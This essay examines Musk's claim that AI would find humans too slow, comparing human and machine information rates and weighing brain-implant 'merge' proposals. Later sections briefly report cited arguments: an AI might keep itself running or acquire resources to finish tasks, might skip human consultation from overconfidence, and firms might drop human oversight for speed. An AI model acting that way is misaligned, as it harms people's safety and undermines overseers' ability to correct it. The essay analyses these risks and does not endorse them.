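# Whether AI would find humans too slow, and whether brain implants blur the line between human and artificial minds

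## The claim, the reply and what each assumes

Writers and engineers have wondered for more than 150 years what would happen to people if machines surpassed them. One pessimistic answer is that very fast, capable machines would find ordinary people too slow and limited to be worth consulting or employing. A common reply is that brain implants and other fast links could join people to machines until it made little sense to distinguish humans from AI. Several technology executives who build or fund such implants favour this kind of merger, in which people and AI would work as one mind.

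A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so someone who picks one of eight buttons every second communicates at three bits per second. Latency is the delay between a request or intention and the response to it. A high bit rate doesn't guarantee low latency. For example, a lorry full of hard disks moves a huge number of bits per second, averaged over its journey, but the data doesn't arrive until the lorry does. A person can be slow in either sense, and improving one may not improve the other.

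A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer to read brain signals or stimulate the brain. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish invasive BCIs, which have surgically implanted electrodes, from devices that detect brain activity from outside the skull. Designers have developed both mainly for patients, such as people with paralysis. An unaugmented human is a person with no implant or other direct link between the nervous system and a computer.

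Superintelligence here means an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition, which Erler and Müller quote, covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains, whatever it is made of and whether or not it is conscious. Under that definition, a person coupled closely enough to a computer might also qualify.

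### Where the argument comes from

The comparison behind the pessimistic answer is older than electronic computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and concluded that people were building their own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected machines to treat people well for the same reason people mostly treat their horses well, which is that they depend on them. Machines would need people for fuel, repairs and above all the making of new machines. The good treatment would last only as long as the dependence, and he allowed that machines might one day reproduce without help. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

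Two years later, in an 1865 article reprinted next to the letter in his *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler argued the opposite. He called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures that might triumph over mankind, and described them instead as extra limbs. In his account, an umbrella is an organ, a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. The article is partly a joke, but one consequence of its argument recurs in the modern debate. If machines are limbs, the important division is between people with many of them and people with few, which for Butler meant the rich and the poor.

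J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, treated the mismatch of speeds as an engineering problem. He described people as flexible but "noisy, narrow-band devices", and computers as fast, accurate and rigid. He tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting figures. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. A computer could take over that work while the person set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results. Any large computer of the day was too fast and too costly to work with one person in real time, so Licklider proposed that the machine divide its time among many users. This would not make people any faster, but one user's pauses would waste little of the machine's time.

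Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) also reads the paper as saying that the period may be temporary but still long enough to deserve thought.

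Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, revived the worry but proposed a different remedy. In August 2014, as Arena recounts in *The Silicon Man*, he posted his hope that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control). In a later interview, which Axios summarised in *Elon Musk*, he pointed to gorillas and chimpanzees, which humans, a cleverer primate, have confined to small habitats, and proposed "symbiosis" with AI through implants. The best-known version of the worry, from the summer of 2024, is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Musk said that even in the most benign scenario, an AI that can communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second will get bored waiting for a person who communicates at bits per second. "It's like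 talking to a tree," he said. Fortune (2024) brought the remark to a wider audience.

In that interview, he reasoned that people average less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. The conclusion does not follow, because a word usually carries several bits. The error hardly matters next to a supposed gap of a trillion to one, but it is a reason to check the other figures in this debate.

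In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, made a similar proposal but said almost nothing about speed of communication. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. It might continue through electrodes in the brain, or through everybody becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between two species that both want to be dominant, but not between members of one team who care about each other. Alex Hudson (2017) replied that December that this assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. This is a good objection, because fear of conflict gives people a reason to want a merger but gives a much stronger party very little reason to agree to one.

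OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) that it was funding a laboratory that aims to connect brains to AI at much higher bandwidth, meaning more bits per second. Altman had co-founded the laboratory in a personal capacity.

### The argument in three premises

The pessimistic answer needs three premises, and its defenders rarely set them out side by side.

- *The gap:* machines will be much faster and more capable than unaugmented humans.
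- *The assessment:* those machines, or whoever deploys them, will assess people by that gap.
- *The cost:* an unfavourable assessment will cost people their influence, their work or their safety.

Measurement can settle part of the claim about the gap, but its boldest versions rest on physics. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps far more. That limit doesn't establish what anyone will build or when. Speed is also different from capability. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, illustrate this with the pocket calculator, which took over arithmetic but still needed people who understood when and how to apply it. They worry that AI systems increasingly do that part as well.

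The claim about assessment is the least obvious of the three and gets the least defence. People are far faster than trees and still value them for fruit, for shade and sometimes for their own sake. Musk himself suggested a reason an AI might value humans despite the gap in speed. When the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk said they might serve as a "source of will". In his account, the cortex, the thinking and planning part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, which supplies basic drives, yet it spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's drives. An AI might do the same for people. The analogy shows that a cleverer system can serve a simpler one, but not that an AI would, because the parts of a brain evolved together in one body and depend on its survival, and nothing comparable ties an AI to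 its users unless somebody arranges it.

Being ranked low does not necessarily cause harm. Butler's horses, for example, rank far below their owners but can live comfortably while their owners need them. Whether people could lose out after an unfavourable assessment therefore depends on whether anyone still needs them and, if nobody does, on who holds power.

### What "judged inadequate" can mean

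The phrase covers at least three different events, and each calls for its own evidence.

The claim that AI would find humans too slow can describe an attitude, such as contempt, impatience or boredom. Musk's tree comparison fits this reading, as does Altman's suggestion that an AI might find the differences between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing". Supporting it would require evidence that AI systems have such attitudes, or at least behave as if they did. Even then, an attitude harms nobody until somebody acts on it, and someone who is bored can still do their job.

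It can also describe a calculation. Suppose that a person's answer would improve a decision by an expected amount G, that waiting costs c per hour, and that the answer takes L hours to arrive. Asking pays when

G > c × L.

If, for example, an answer is worth $500 and waiting costs $100 an hour, a two-hour wait is justified but a six-hour wait is not. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the machine gets bored. The machine's speed matters through c, the value of what would otherwise get done in the meantime. Licklider's time-sharing lowers c because the machine works for others while it waits, whereas a race against rivals raises it. G, the value of the answer, has little to do with speed. It depends on whether the person knows, notices or wants something that the machine cannot supply for itself. If G is zero, asking is a waste even when the answer comes instantly.

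The phrase can also describe a choice by firms and states to use machines instead of people, with no AI judging anybody. Licklider noticed an early form of this in some large control systems of the 1950s, where the remaining operators were there mainly to do what designers had failed to automate. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to whole societies. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would lose ground to one that lets AI systems decide faster. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than by its citizens' labour would have little incentive to give those citizens a say. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. So people could lose influence, work and safety without any AI considering them slow. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had described a similar path two years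 earlier, in which companies gain an advantage by replacing their employees and society gradually slides into dependence.

This is reasoning from incentives, and the long record that Kulveit and colleagues cite does not yet show the decline they fear, since labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work. That could be right, but it is a claim about capability and price, which employment data can test and which does not depend on whether machines get bored. Much of the pessimistic answer's force comes from conflating these readings, which attaches the image of a bored machine to harm in the labour market.

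### Two replies that sound like one

People who recommend merging with AI usually make two claims together. The catching-up reply is that a fast link between brain and computer lets people keep up with AI. The boundary reply is that the link removes the boundary between them, so there are no longer two sides for one to judge the other.

Dean Ball makes the catching-up reply in *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He writes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way" to keep up with the flood of invention and complexity that AI will release, though he thinks headsets and earphones might be enough, without surgery. Altman's one team and Butler's umbrella are both versions of the boundary reply. Musk makes both replies in the same interview. He wants implants because people communicate too slowly, and he tells his host that he is "already a cyborg" because his phone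 and computer form a third layer on top of the limbic system and the cortex.

Those two remarks show that the replies are independent. If a phone already makes its owner part machine, the boundary has blurred but the slowness has remained, since slowness is Musk's whole reason for wanting an implant. It is just as easy to imagine faster communication that leaves the boundary in place. A person with a very fast implant might exchange messages with an AI that remains a separate party with its own aims, just as two traders with an excellent telephone line still have separate interests and can still cheat each other. Catching up depends on rates and delays, while whether a boundary remains depends on what belongs to a person's mind and whose goals the combined system pursues.

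Each reply also has its own gap. In the reply about catching up, it is unclear who gets faster. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from tools with the example of a calculator, which gives its user the right product without making the user any better at multiplication. A link to an AI could work the same way, producing brilliant results to which the person contributes almost nothing. In the terms used above, the link would shorten L and leave G unchanged. An employer comparing that pair with the AI alone would want to know what the person adds. The AI also has an advantage that no implant confers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a trained person, can be copied for the price of computing power.

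The boundary reply has a different difficulty, because some parts of a merged system can still be slower than others. If the biological part delays the rest, the question of whether to wait for it arises again inside the merged mind. It is also unclear what would survive the merger. A critic in The Nation (2026) takes Altman's essay as a sign that he does not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long, which is hard to dispute if "merge" is read strictly. Defenders can answer that writing also changed human minds, and that few people regret it.

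Neither reply helps people who stay unaugmented, the group the pessimistic answer was about. Musk said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that a person with an implant could communicate at the new speeds only with others who had one, because everyone else would be unable to absorb the signals fast enough. People with implants would then find other people too slow. Ball hopes that people will be able to opt out of the merge for medical, family or religious reasons, but he is not sure this is possible and says it worries him most.

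## How much slower people are than machines

The pessimistic answer assumes that people without implants are hopelessly slow. Musk put human speed at bits per second and machine speed at terabits per second. Checking that comparison requires a measure that applies to both. One such measure is information throughput, the number of bits per second by which a person's or machine's choices determine what happens in a task. It excludes anything that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

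### Ten bits a second

The best-known estimate of human speed comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which reviews nearly a century of measurements. Its main example is a typist copying a handwritten page. An advanced typist types 120 words per minute, or ten keystrokes per second at five characters a word.

The next step is to work out how many bits a keystroke carries. A keyboard with 50 keys might suggest log₂ 50, or between five and six bits, but that would be right only if every key were equally likely to come next. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each character carries only about one bit. The sum is therefore

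2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister reached the same figure another way. In the next second, a typist could type any of about 1,000 strings of letters, and choosing one takes about ten bits.

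The general formula is

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting it removes noise, such as whether a key is held down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. For a typist who makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

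A skilled typist working at full speed, about 120 words per minute, produces about ten bits per second. Most people are slower. The New York Times (2024) reported that a Finnish team analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words per minute, or about four bits per second. The other tasks that Zheng and Meister reviewed give rates between about 5 and 50 bits per second.

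| Task | Bits per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | A record of 1,467 digits after five minutes' study |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | about 5 | Laboratory reaction times |
| Moving the forearm between small targets | 10–12 | Practised subjects in bursts of under 20 seconds |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
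| Playing StarCraft at the height of a battle | up to 16.7 | 1,000 actions a minute, at a generous one bit each |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters covered by each glance, at one bit each |
| Naming drawings shown for half a second | 30–50 | Usually two objects, out of about 1,000 possible nouns |

The blindfolded cube record is the best evidence that thought is not much faster than the fingers. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, and the record holder memorized his starting position in 5.5 seconds before he put on the blindfold. He then took about seven seconds to solve it by hand. If his mind were much faster than his hands, he would have spent almost all his time on the moves.

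The highest figures in the table rest on assumptions. The range for reading assumes that the reader takes in every letter the eye covers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an ordinary reading speed for non-fiction of 238 words per minute, which is about 20 bits per second by the calculation used for the typist. The figure for the drawings test depends on a guess about how many nouns a viewer chooses from. Zheng and Meister say their estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of two, which is imprecise by laboratory standards but hardly matters when the supposed gap runs to many billions.

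### What goes in and what comes out

People act on information far more slowly than they receive it. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye has around six million cones, so its capacity is about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round the sensory input to one billion and divide it by ten bits per second, the rate at which people act on information. The result is about 100 million, which they call the sifting number. They could find no convincing explanation for why it is so large.

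The figure for the eye depends on where along the path someone measures it. The retina compresses the picture before sending it through the optic nerve, whose capacity Zheng and Meister put at 100 million bits per second or less. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about ten million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Even the lowest figure is a million times what the typist uses.

People are slower than machines partly because they do one thing at a time. The visual system handles many small patches of a scene in parallel, but people who face two competing tasks have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Machines can avoid this limit by running more copies, which is different from how they avoid the limit on typing speed.

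### Speech

Speech seems to convey information faster than typing, at about 39 bits per second in analyses of recordings in 17 languages. The rate is about the same in each language because people who speak quickly tend to say less with each syllable. If that figure held up, conversation would be four times as fast as typing.

Most of the difference disappears once we account for what the listener already knows from the conversation. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) used a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to estimate how surprising each word was, in bits, given roughly the last half-minute of talk. The word "protein" carries many bits on its own because it is rare, but few after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". Across nearly 55,000 uninterrupted twelve-word stretches, speech averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.2 bits per second. More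 than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

Thirteen bits per second is an average over a few seconds of casual talk, with far more in some seconds, and it depends on the model used. A listener who predicts better than the model, perhaps by watching the speaker's face, would receive fewer bits, and an inattentive listener would receive more. Zheng and Meister also arrive at 13, by applying their typing calculation to the 160 words per minute recommended for narration. The agreement is partly luck, since the people in Bergey and DeDeo's recordings spoke faster than that and each word carried slightly less information. Both calculations place speech close to typing, but Bergey and DeDeo's figure accounts for context, so it better measures what a partner in conversation learns from a person.

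### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the tasks leave out most of what the nervous system does. People stand, walk and catch themselves when they trip without thinking about it. With those signals included, he told The New York Times, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". He and fellow neuroscientist Andrew Pruszynski have also argued that the ten-bit figure leaves out this unconscious control of movement.

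Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, offers a rough idea of the size of the omission. Suppose that a body has 14 major groups of joints, that each can take ten positions, and that posture changes ten times per second. Describing the posture then takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

This vendor's illustration overstates the throughput because it treats every combination of joint positions as equally likely, when a walker's left knee, for example, is easy to predict from the right one a moment earlier. The illustration also counts differences in posture that may not matter to the task. On the other hand, ten positions per joint is coarse, and somebody running over loose rocks needs many small corrections that a typist doesn't. Nobody has settled the matter by measuring the throughput of a whole moving body, and Zheng and Meister found no such measurement even for a fly.

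The objection matters a lot for physical work. A robot that replaces a roofer has to match the roofer's balance as well as his decisions, so ten bits per second is a poor guide to how hard that is. The objection matters much less for whether a machine would consult someone, because people give advice deliberately, in words. Sauerbrei himself called the argument for ten bits per second "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

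Throughput, the amount a person can say in a given time, also does not measure how valuable the information is. An engineer who tells a colleague not to open a valve has communicated perhaps one bit, but it might save the plant.

### The same sum for a machine

A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens per second and each carries about four bits. Its output would then be about 400 bits per second, 40 times the typist's.

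The assumption of four bits per token is reasonable but probably a little high. Bergey and DeDeo's average was 4.04 bits for a whole word, and English text averages very roughly three words to every four tokens, so 100 tokens contain 75 words and about 300 bits. Comparing words per second is simpler, because the number of bits per word cancels out if the machine and the typist are writing the same kind of English. The machine's 75 words per second is about 38 times the typist's two, nearly 90 times the average typing speed, and about 23 times the speed of the people in the recorded conversations.

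The ratio is proportional to the machine's speed, so it would be 20 at 50 tokens per second and 400 at 1,000. Models, chips and prices differ too much for a single number to describe "AI", and speeds change quickly. But output would have to rise by a factor of billions to reach Musk's terabits.

The factor of 40 compares the machine with a typist who is only copying. People compose far more slowly than they copy, so the factor understates the machine's lead on original work. But many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the user has to wait. If nine tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the answer arrives at only 40 bits per second on the illustrative figures, four times the typist's rate. A person who already knows that the answer is "no" will often answer sooner than such a model.

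The speed gap is larger in reading than in writing. A model can process the tokens of a long document in parallel before it starts its reply, while a person reads a few words at each glance. So if a machine's task requires someone's opinion of a 300-page contract, most of the wait will be for the person to read it.

### Musk's tree

Musk's tree comparison implies a ratio of 100 billion, with ten bits per second for the person and one terabit per second for the machine. The illustrative measurement above gives a ratio of 40.

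The two answers differ mainly because a terabit per second describes interface capacity, the number of bits a link can carry, whether or not those bits express anything. A model doesn't make a trillion bits' worth of choices each second. To do that at four bits per token, it would have to write 250 billion tokens per second, the combined output of 2.5 billion copies writing 100 tokens per second each. Eight billion people typing at championship speed would together produce only 80 billion bits per second.

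A comparison of capacities should use capacity for both the person and the machine. A person's senses take in about a billion bits per second, so a terabit link has about 1,000 times the capacity of human input. Neither version of the comparison comes anywhere near the ratio in Musk's remark, which compares the rate at which a person makes choices with the capacity of a machine's cables.

Machines can drop human language when they talk to one another. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began in English, detected that they were both AIs, and switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow. They conclude that there is no reason for machines to keep to a code designed for human listeners. That is true of sending a message, but if each agent still has to generate its message token by token, sending it faster doesn't make it quicker to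 write.

Musk made an error in calculating that people average less than one bit per second over a day, but the figure may still be right. At 4.04 bits per word, one bit per second for 24 hours is about 21,400 words, so anyone who says and writes fewer words than that in a day averages less than one bit per second. Even so, this average isn't comparable to a machine's peak rate of terabits per second, because it includes the hours when the person is asleep and nobody is waiting for a reply, while the peak rate excludes the time when the machine has nothing to send.

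A factor of 40 is easier to picture than terabits. In the same interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk said that speech at a tenth of its normal speed would be agonizing. At a fortieth, a sentence that normally takes ten seconds would take almost seven minutes. A person speaking that slowly would still be much faster than a tree, and whether a machine would mind the wait is a separate question.

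### Why hertz mislead

Another popular comparison is of hardware rather than behaviour. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles per second, a ratio of ten million. *Brain* (2014), a paper on how the brain might compute with noisy signals, gives a similar ratio, about 20 million.

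The numbers are correct, but a clock cycle doesn't correspond to a thought. A two-gigahertz processor that writes 100 tokens per second uses 20 million cycles per token. A neuron firing at its top rate could fire 20 times between two of the typist's keystrokes. The machine's cycles are far shorter, but it uses far more of them, so a ten-million-fold advantage in hertz can shrink to a 40-fold advantage in writing speed.

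The brain also does much more in parallel. Zheng and Meister count about 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons influence one another. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) cites Bostrom's upper estimate of about 10¹⁷ operations per second for the whole brain, and notes that the brain's parallelism exceeds that of modern processors by several orders of magnitude. Multiplying such figures would measure the speed of thought no better than comparing hertz, because nobody knows how many of those operations a given thought requires.

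A nerve impulse isn't equivalent to a clock tick either. *Brain* suggests that a single impulse could carry orders of magnitude more than one bit. The measurements that Zheng and Meister collected are lower, between one and four bits, but even at that rate a typical neuron in the cortex, firing a few times per second, transmits about as much information as the typist. This is a reason to doubt that a person's speed can be inferred from the speed of their neurons. Using the cortex's average firing rate instead of the 200-hertz peak would widen the hardware gap to a factor of several hundred million without changing how fast the typist types.

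How much slower people are than machines depends more on the task than on clock speed. A laptop can multiply the first 100 whole numbers together in under a millisecond, which would take a person a long time. Yet a person shown many lines of text can spot the odd one out without reading each character. Because its components are fast, a machine could in principle carry out a sequence of steps much more quickly than neurons can, and the claim that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than people depends on this potential. But component speed isn't enough to predict how fast a particular system will answer a particular question.

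### Four kinds of speed

A factor of 40 describes how much faster one copy of a model writes than a person does. A firm deciding whether to wait for an employee would also care about latency, how many copies it can run and how long the whole job takes. The gap between the same person and model can vary enormously depending on which of these is measured.

Laboratories have measured people's minimum response time well. In the experiments with lamps, response time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. At five bits per second, each additional bit adds about 0.2 seconds, so choosing among eight lamps takes about 0.4 seconds longer than choosing between two. A simple electronic controller can react thousands of times faster than a person, but a language model that reasons at length before replying may take minutes.

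Outside the laboratory, the nervous system accounts for little of the delay. If a machine emails a colleague at six in the evening and gets a 50-word reply at nine the next morning, it has waited 15 hours for something that takes about a minute to type at average speed. Asking somebody who is awake would save nearly all of that time, while doubling the person's typing speed would save half a minute.

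The number of copies of a model running at once changes the comparison more than the speed of each copy. Meister told Scientific American that the mismatch in the brain would be smaller "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel", each at ten bits per second. People can't do that, but an organisation can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reportedly had roughly 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) running at once in September 2026. If each produced the illustrative 400 bits per second, together they would produce 12 million bits per second, as much as 1.2 million championship typists.

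That sum assumes that all the agents write continuously and that everything they write is useful. In practice, agents wait for programs to finish, repeat one another's work and use some of their output to coordinate. More importantly, a fleet helps only with work that can be divided. Thirty thousand agents can check 30,000 documents at once, but they can't finish a proof 30,000 times sooner if each step depends on the one before. Human organisations face the same problem, so a fair comparison would be between a fleet and a company or profession, not a fleet and one person.

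The time to finish a whole task is what a customer notices, and it is the hardest of the four to predict from the others. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, reportedly finished porting it in 11 days with AI agents. Porting means rewriting a program so that it works on a different foundation. In 11 days, a single copy writing 100 tokens per second without a break would produce about 95 million tokens, so writing speed was unlikely to be the main constraint. Running the tests, finding out why something failed and deciding what to do about it also take time.

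Eleven days is impressive, but calculating relative speed requires an estimate of how long people would have needed. If a team would have taken a year (an invented figure), the agents were about 33 times faster. A port also suits machines unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, and automatic tests can check whether it does, so the agents can try, fail and try again without waiting for a person or a physical process. The same speedup is unlikely in a project that starts with finding out what the customer wants.

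### Fast minds in a slow world

Future machines may be much more than 40 times as fast as people. Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which thinks better rather than merely faster. His example is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Running at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

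To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the physical world would seem almost still. A teacup that falls for half a second would seem to take well over an hour to reach the floor. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps*, suggests showing people extreme slow-motion footage of a crowd to give them a sense of how humans might look to a very fast AI. This is a good way to make the ratio vivid, because viewers have time to look around, make a plan and change their minds while the people on screen barely move.

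However, the footage shows only what the fast party could think during the wait, not how much it could get done. A fast mind that wants to know whether a drug works still has to give it to somebody and wait. Thinking faster also doesn't make cells divide, concrete harden, or the members of a court or parliament reach a decision any sooner.

Suppose a research project needs ten weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about ten minutes. The experiments still take 40 weeks, so the whole project is only 1.25 times faster.

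A fast thinker could shorten those 40 weeks by spending what would be years of human thought choosing the most informative experiment, by running several at once, or by replacing some of them with simulations. It could also design better equipment, although a person or machine would still have to build it. Some fields involve hardly any physical waiting. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and most software can be tested on the machine that wrote it. In those fields, faster thinking leads almost directly to faster results, so waiting for humans holds back more work.

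When experiments or construction set the pace, consulting a slow adviser causes less delay. A machine that must wait 40 weeks for a result loses almost no time by asking a person for an opinion and getting it the next day, as long as the answer arrives before the next decision is due.

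## Whether an AI would hold slowness against people

Even when people hold up a machine's work, the machine would not necessarily think less of them for it. In his tree comparison, Musk assumes that it would by giving the AI a human reaction, boredom.

### Boredom and contempt

Psychologists commonly explain boredom as a signal that an activity isn't worth the attention it takes. The feeling is unpleasant, so it pushes the person towards something else. That is useful to an animal with one body, one stream of attention and a limited life. Contempt marks somebody as low in standing, and showing it encourages others to treat them the same way. That is useful only to a creature that lives among rivals and gains from its own rank.

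An AI could get bored while waiting for a reply only if it kept running during the wait, the wait used up something scarce, and it had an internal state that built up as unrewarding time passed and made it more likely to drop the task. If boredom has to feel like something, the AI would also have to be conscious, but a machine that met the first three conditions could behave like a bored person whether or not it was conscious.

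In ordinary use, today's language models don't meet the first condition. A model starts computing when a message arrives and stops when it has finished its reply. If the user takes a week to answer, the model does nothing with that conversation in the meantime. Unless the software adds a timestamp, the model receives the same text as if the user had answered in a second. An agent that checks its inbox every minute comes closer to someone waiting in front of a tree, but whoever runs the agent can pause it or give it other work.

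The other two conditions depend on how the AI is designed. Engineers who train game-playing programs sometimes add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the program explores. The result resembles boredom, since the program leaves places that have become familiar. An AI trained like this and left running might well turn away from people who need a minute to produce a sentence. The reward would cause this behaviour, which speed alone would not produce.

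Contempt requires more than noticing that people are slow. An AI would have to represent people as having a rank, have some stake in its own rank, and treat people worse as a result. Language models can write contemptuous sentences because they learned from text that contains many of them, so a model's own words are poor evidence of whether it holds people in contempt. A chatbot that calls its users tedious may be continuing a familiar kind of story, and one that professes endless patience may be doing what its developer trained it to do.

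The danger from AI doesn't depend on whether it holds slowness against people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. A system pursuing a task may acquire resources or keep itself running to improve its chances of finishing, and such actions can harm people even if the system is neither hostile nor conscious. They add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, use the phrase "cognitive indifference" for a superintelligence that uses the planet's resources without regard to whether people exist. In a simpler case, a web server that drops a connection when the other side takes too long to respond shuts out people with slow connections without any hostility toward them.

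Evidence that an AI feels no contempt for people would be only slightly reassuring, but evidence of real contempt would still be worrying, because a contemptuous AI might ignore people even when asking them would serve its own goals.

### When asking a person pays

An AI could do by calculation roughly what boredom does for people, which is to compare what the present activity yields with what else the time could bring. The rule given earlier weighed the value of an answer, G, against the cost of waiting for it. For an AI with a goal, G has two parts: the chance p that the answer changes what the AI does, and the loss L that the change avoids. If the answer takes d hours and each hour of delay costs c, asking pays when

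pL > cd.

(L stood for the hours of waiting in the earlier rule. Here it is an amount of money, and d is the delay.)

Suppose p is 2 per cent, the person replies in eight hours, and each hour costs $500. The first two rows of the table show the calculation for a large possible loss and a small one, and the rest change one number at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Value of asking, pL | Cost of waiting, cd | Does asking pay? |
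|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss of $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Possible loss of $50,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | No |
| $50,000, but the reply takes one hour | $1,000 | $500 | Yes |
| $1,000,000, but p is 0.2 per cent | $2,000 | $4,000 | No |

A person's slowness affects d, and their inadequacy affects p. In the case with $50,000 at stake, only the delay rules out the person's advice, which would be worth having if it came within two hours. In the last row, the person helps too rarely to justify an eight-hour wait.

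The machine's own speed matters only through its effect on c. Even a mind that could do nine years of thinking in the eight hours would lose little by waiting if that thinking did little to advance its goal.

An AI can also make asking cheaper. It might take a first step that it can undo later and carry on while it waits, or it might ask one question that covers many cases. If a single answer settles 100 decisions with $50,000 at stake in each, and p is 2 per cent for the whole batch, asking is worth $100,000 and still costs $4,000. This suggests that slow people can contribute more by setting general policies than by approving decisions one at a time.

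The rule overstates the value of asking people, because it assumes that their answers only ever improve decisions. Suppose a person's answer prevents a loss of $1,000,000 in 2 per cent of cases but causes an equal loss in 1 per cent. The value of asking then halves from $20,000 to $10,000. If the answer also causes a loss in 2 per cent of cases, asking is worth nothing, and it would be accurate to call the person inadequate for that decision.

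The AI may get this wrong, since it has to estimate p before it asks. An AI that puts p at 0.2 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent will skip a question worth $20,000 because it appears worth only $2,000. This overconfidence would look like contempt to the person left out. It could also last a long time, because the AI won't find out what the answers would have been if it never asks.

So far the person has served only as a source of information. An AI might also value human choice for its own sake, which adds an amount V to the benefit of asking:

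pL + V > cd.

With $50,000 at stake, any V above $3,000 is enough to make the AI wait. A family deciding where to live may want to make the decision themselves even if an AI could predict it perfectly, so there is still a reason to ask when p is zero. A developer could go further and require human approval before the AI acts, however much the delay costs.

Two AIs with the same speed, abilities and facts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a person is worth waiting for if their goals differ. This is more hopeful than the tree comparison suggests, but somebody has to give the AI a goal that includes people's choices, and that goal has to last as the AI becomes more capable.

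### Lovelock's plants

James Lovelock, the scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis, predicted in his 2019 book *Novacene* an age of electronic beings that would grow out of AI and design themselves. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no human parts. He expected them to think about 10,000 times faster than people. He thought people were faster than plants by roughly the same factor, so cyborgs would see us much as we see a garden.

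Lovelock was still hopeful. He thought the electronic beings would share the planet with people and need it to stay cool. Since living things help keep it cool, the beings would have a reason to work with people to look after the living Earth.

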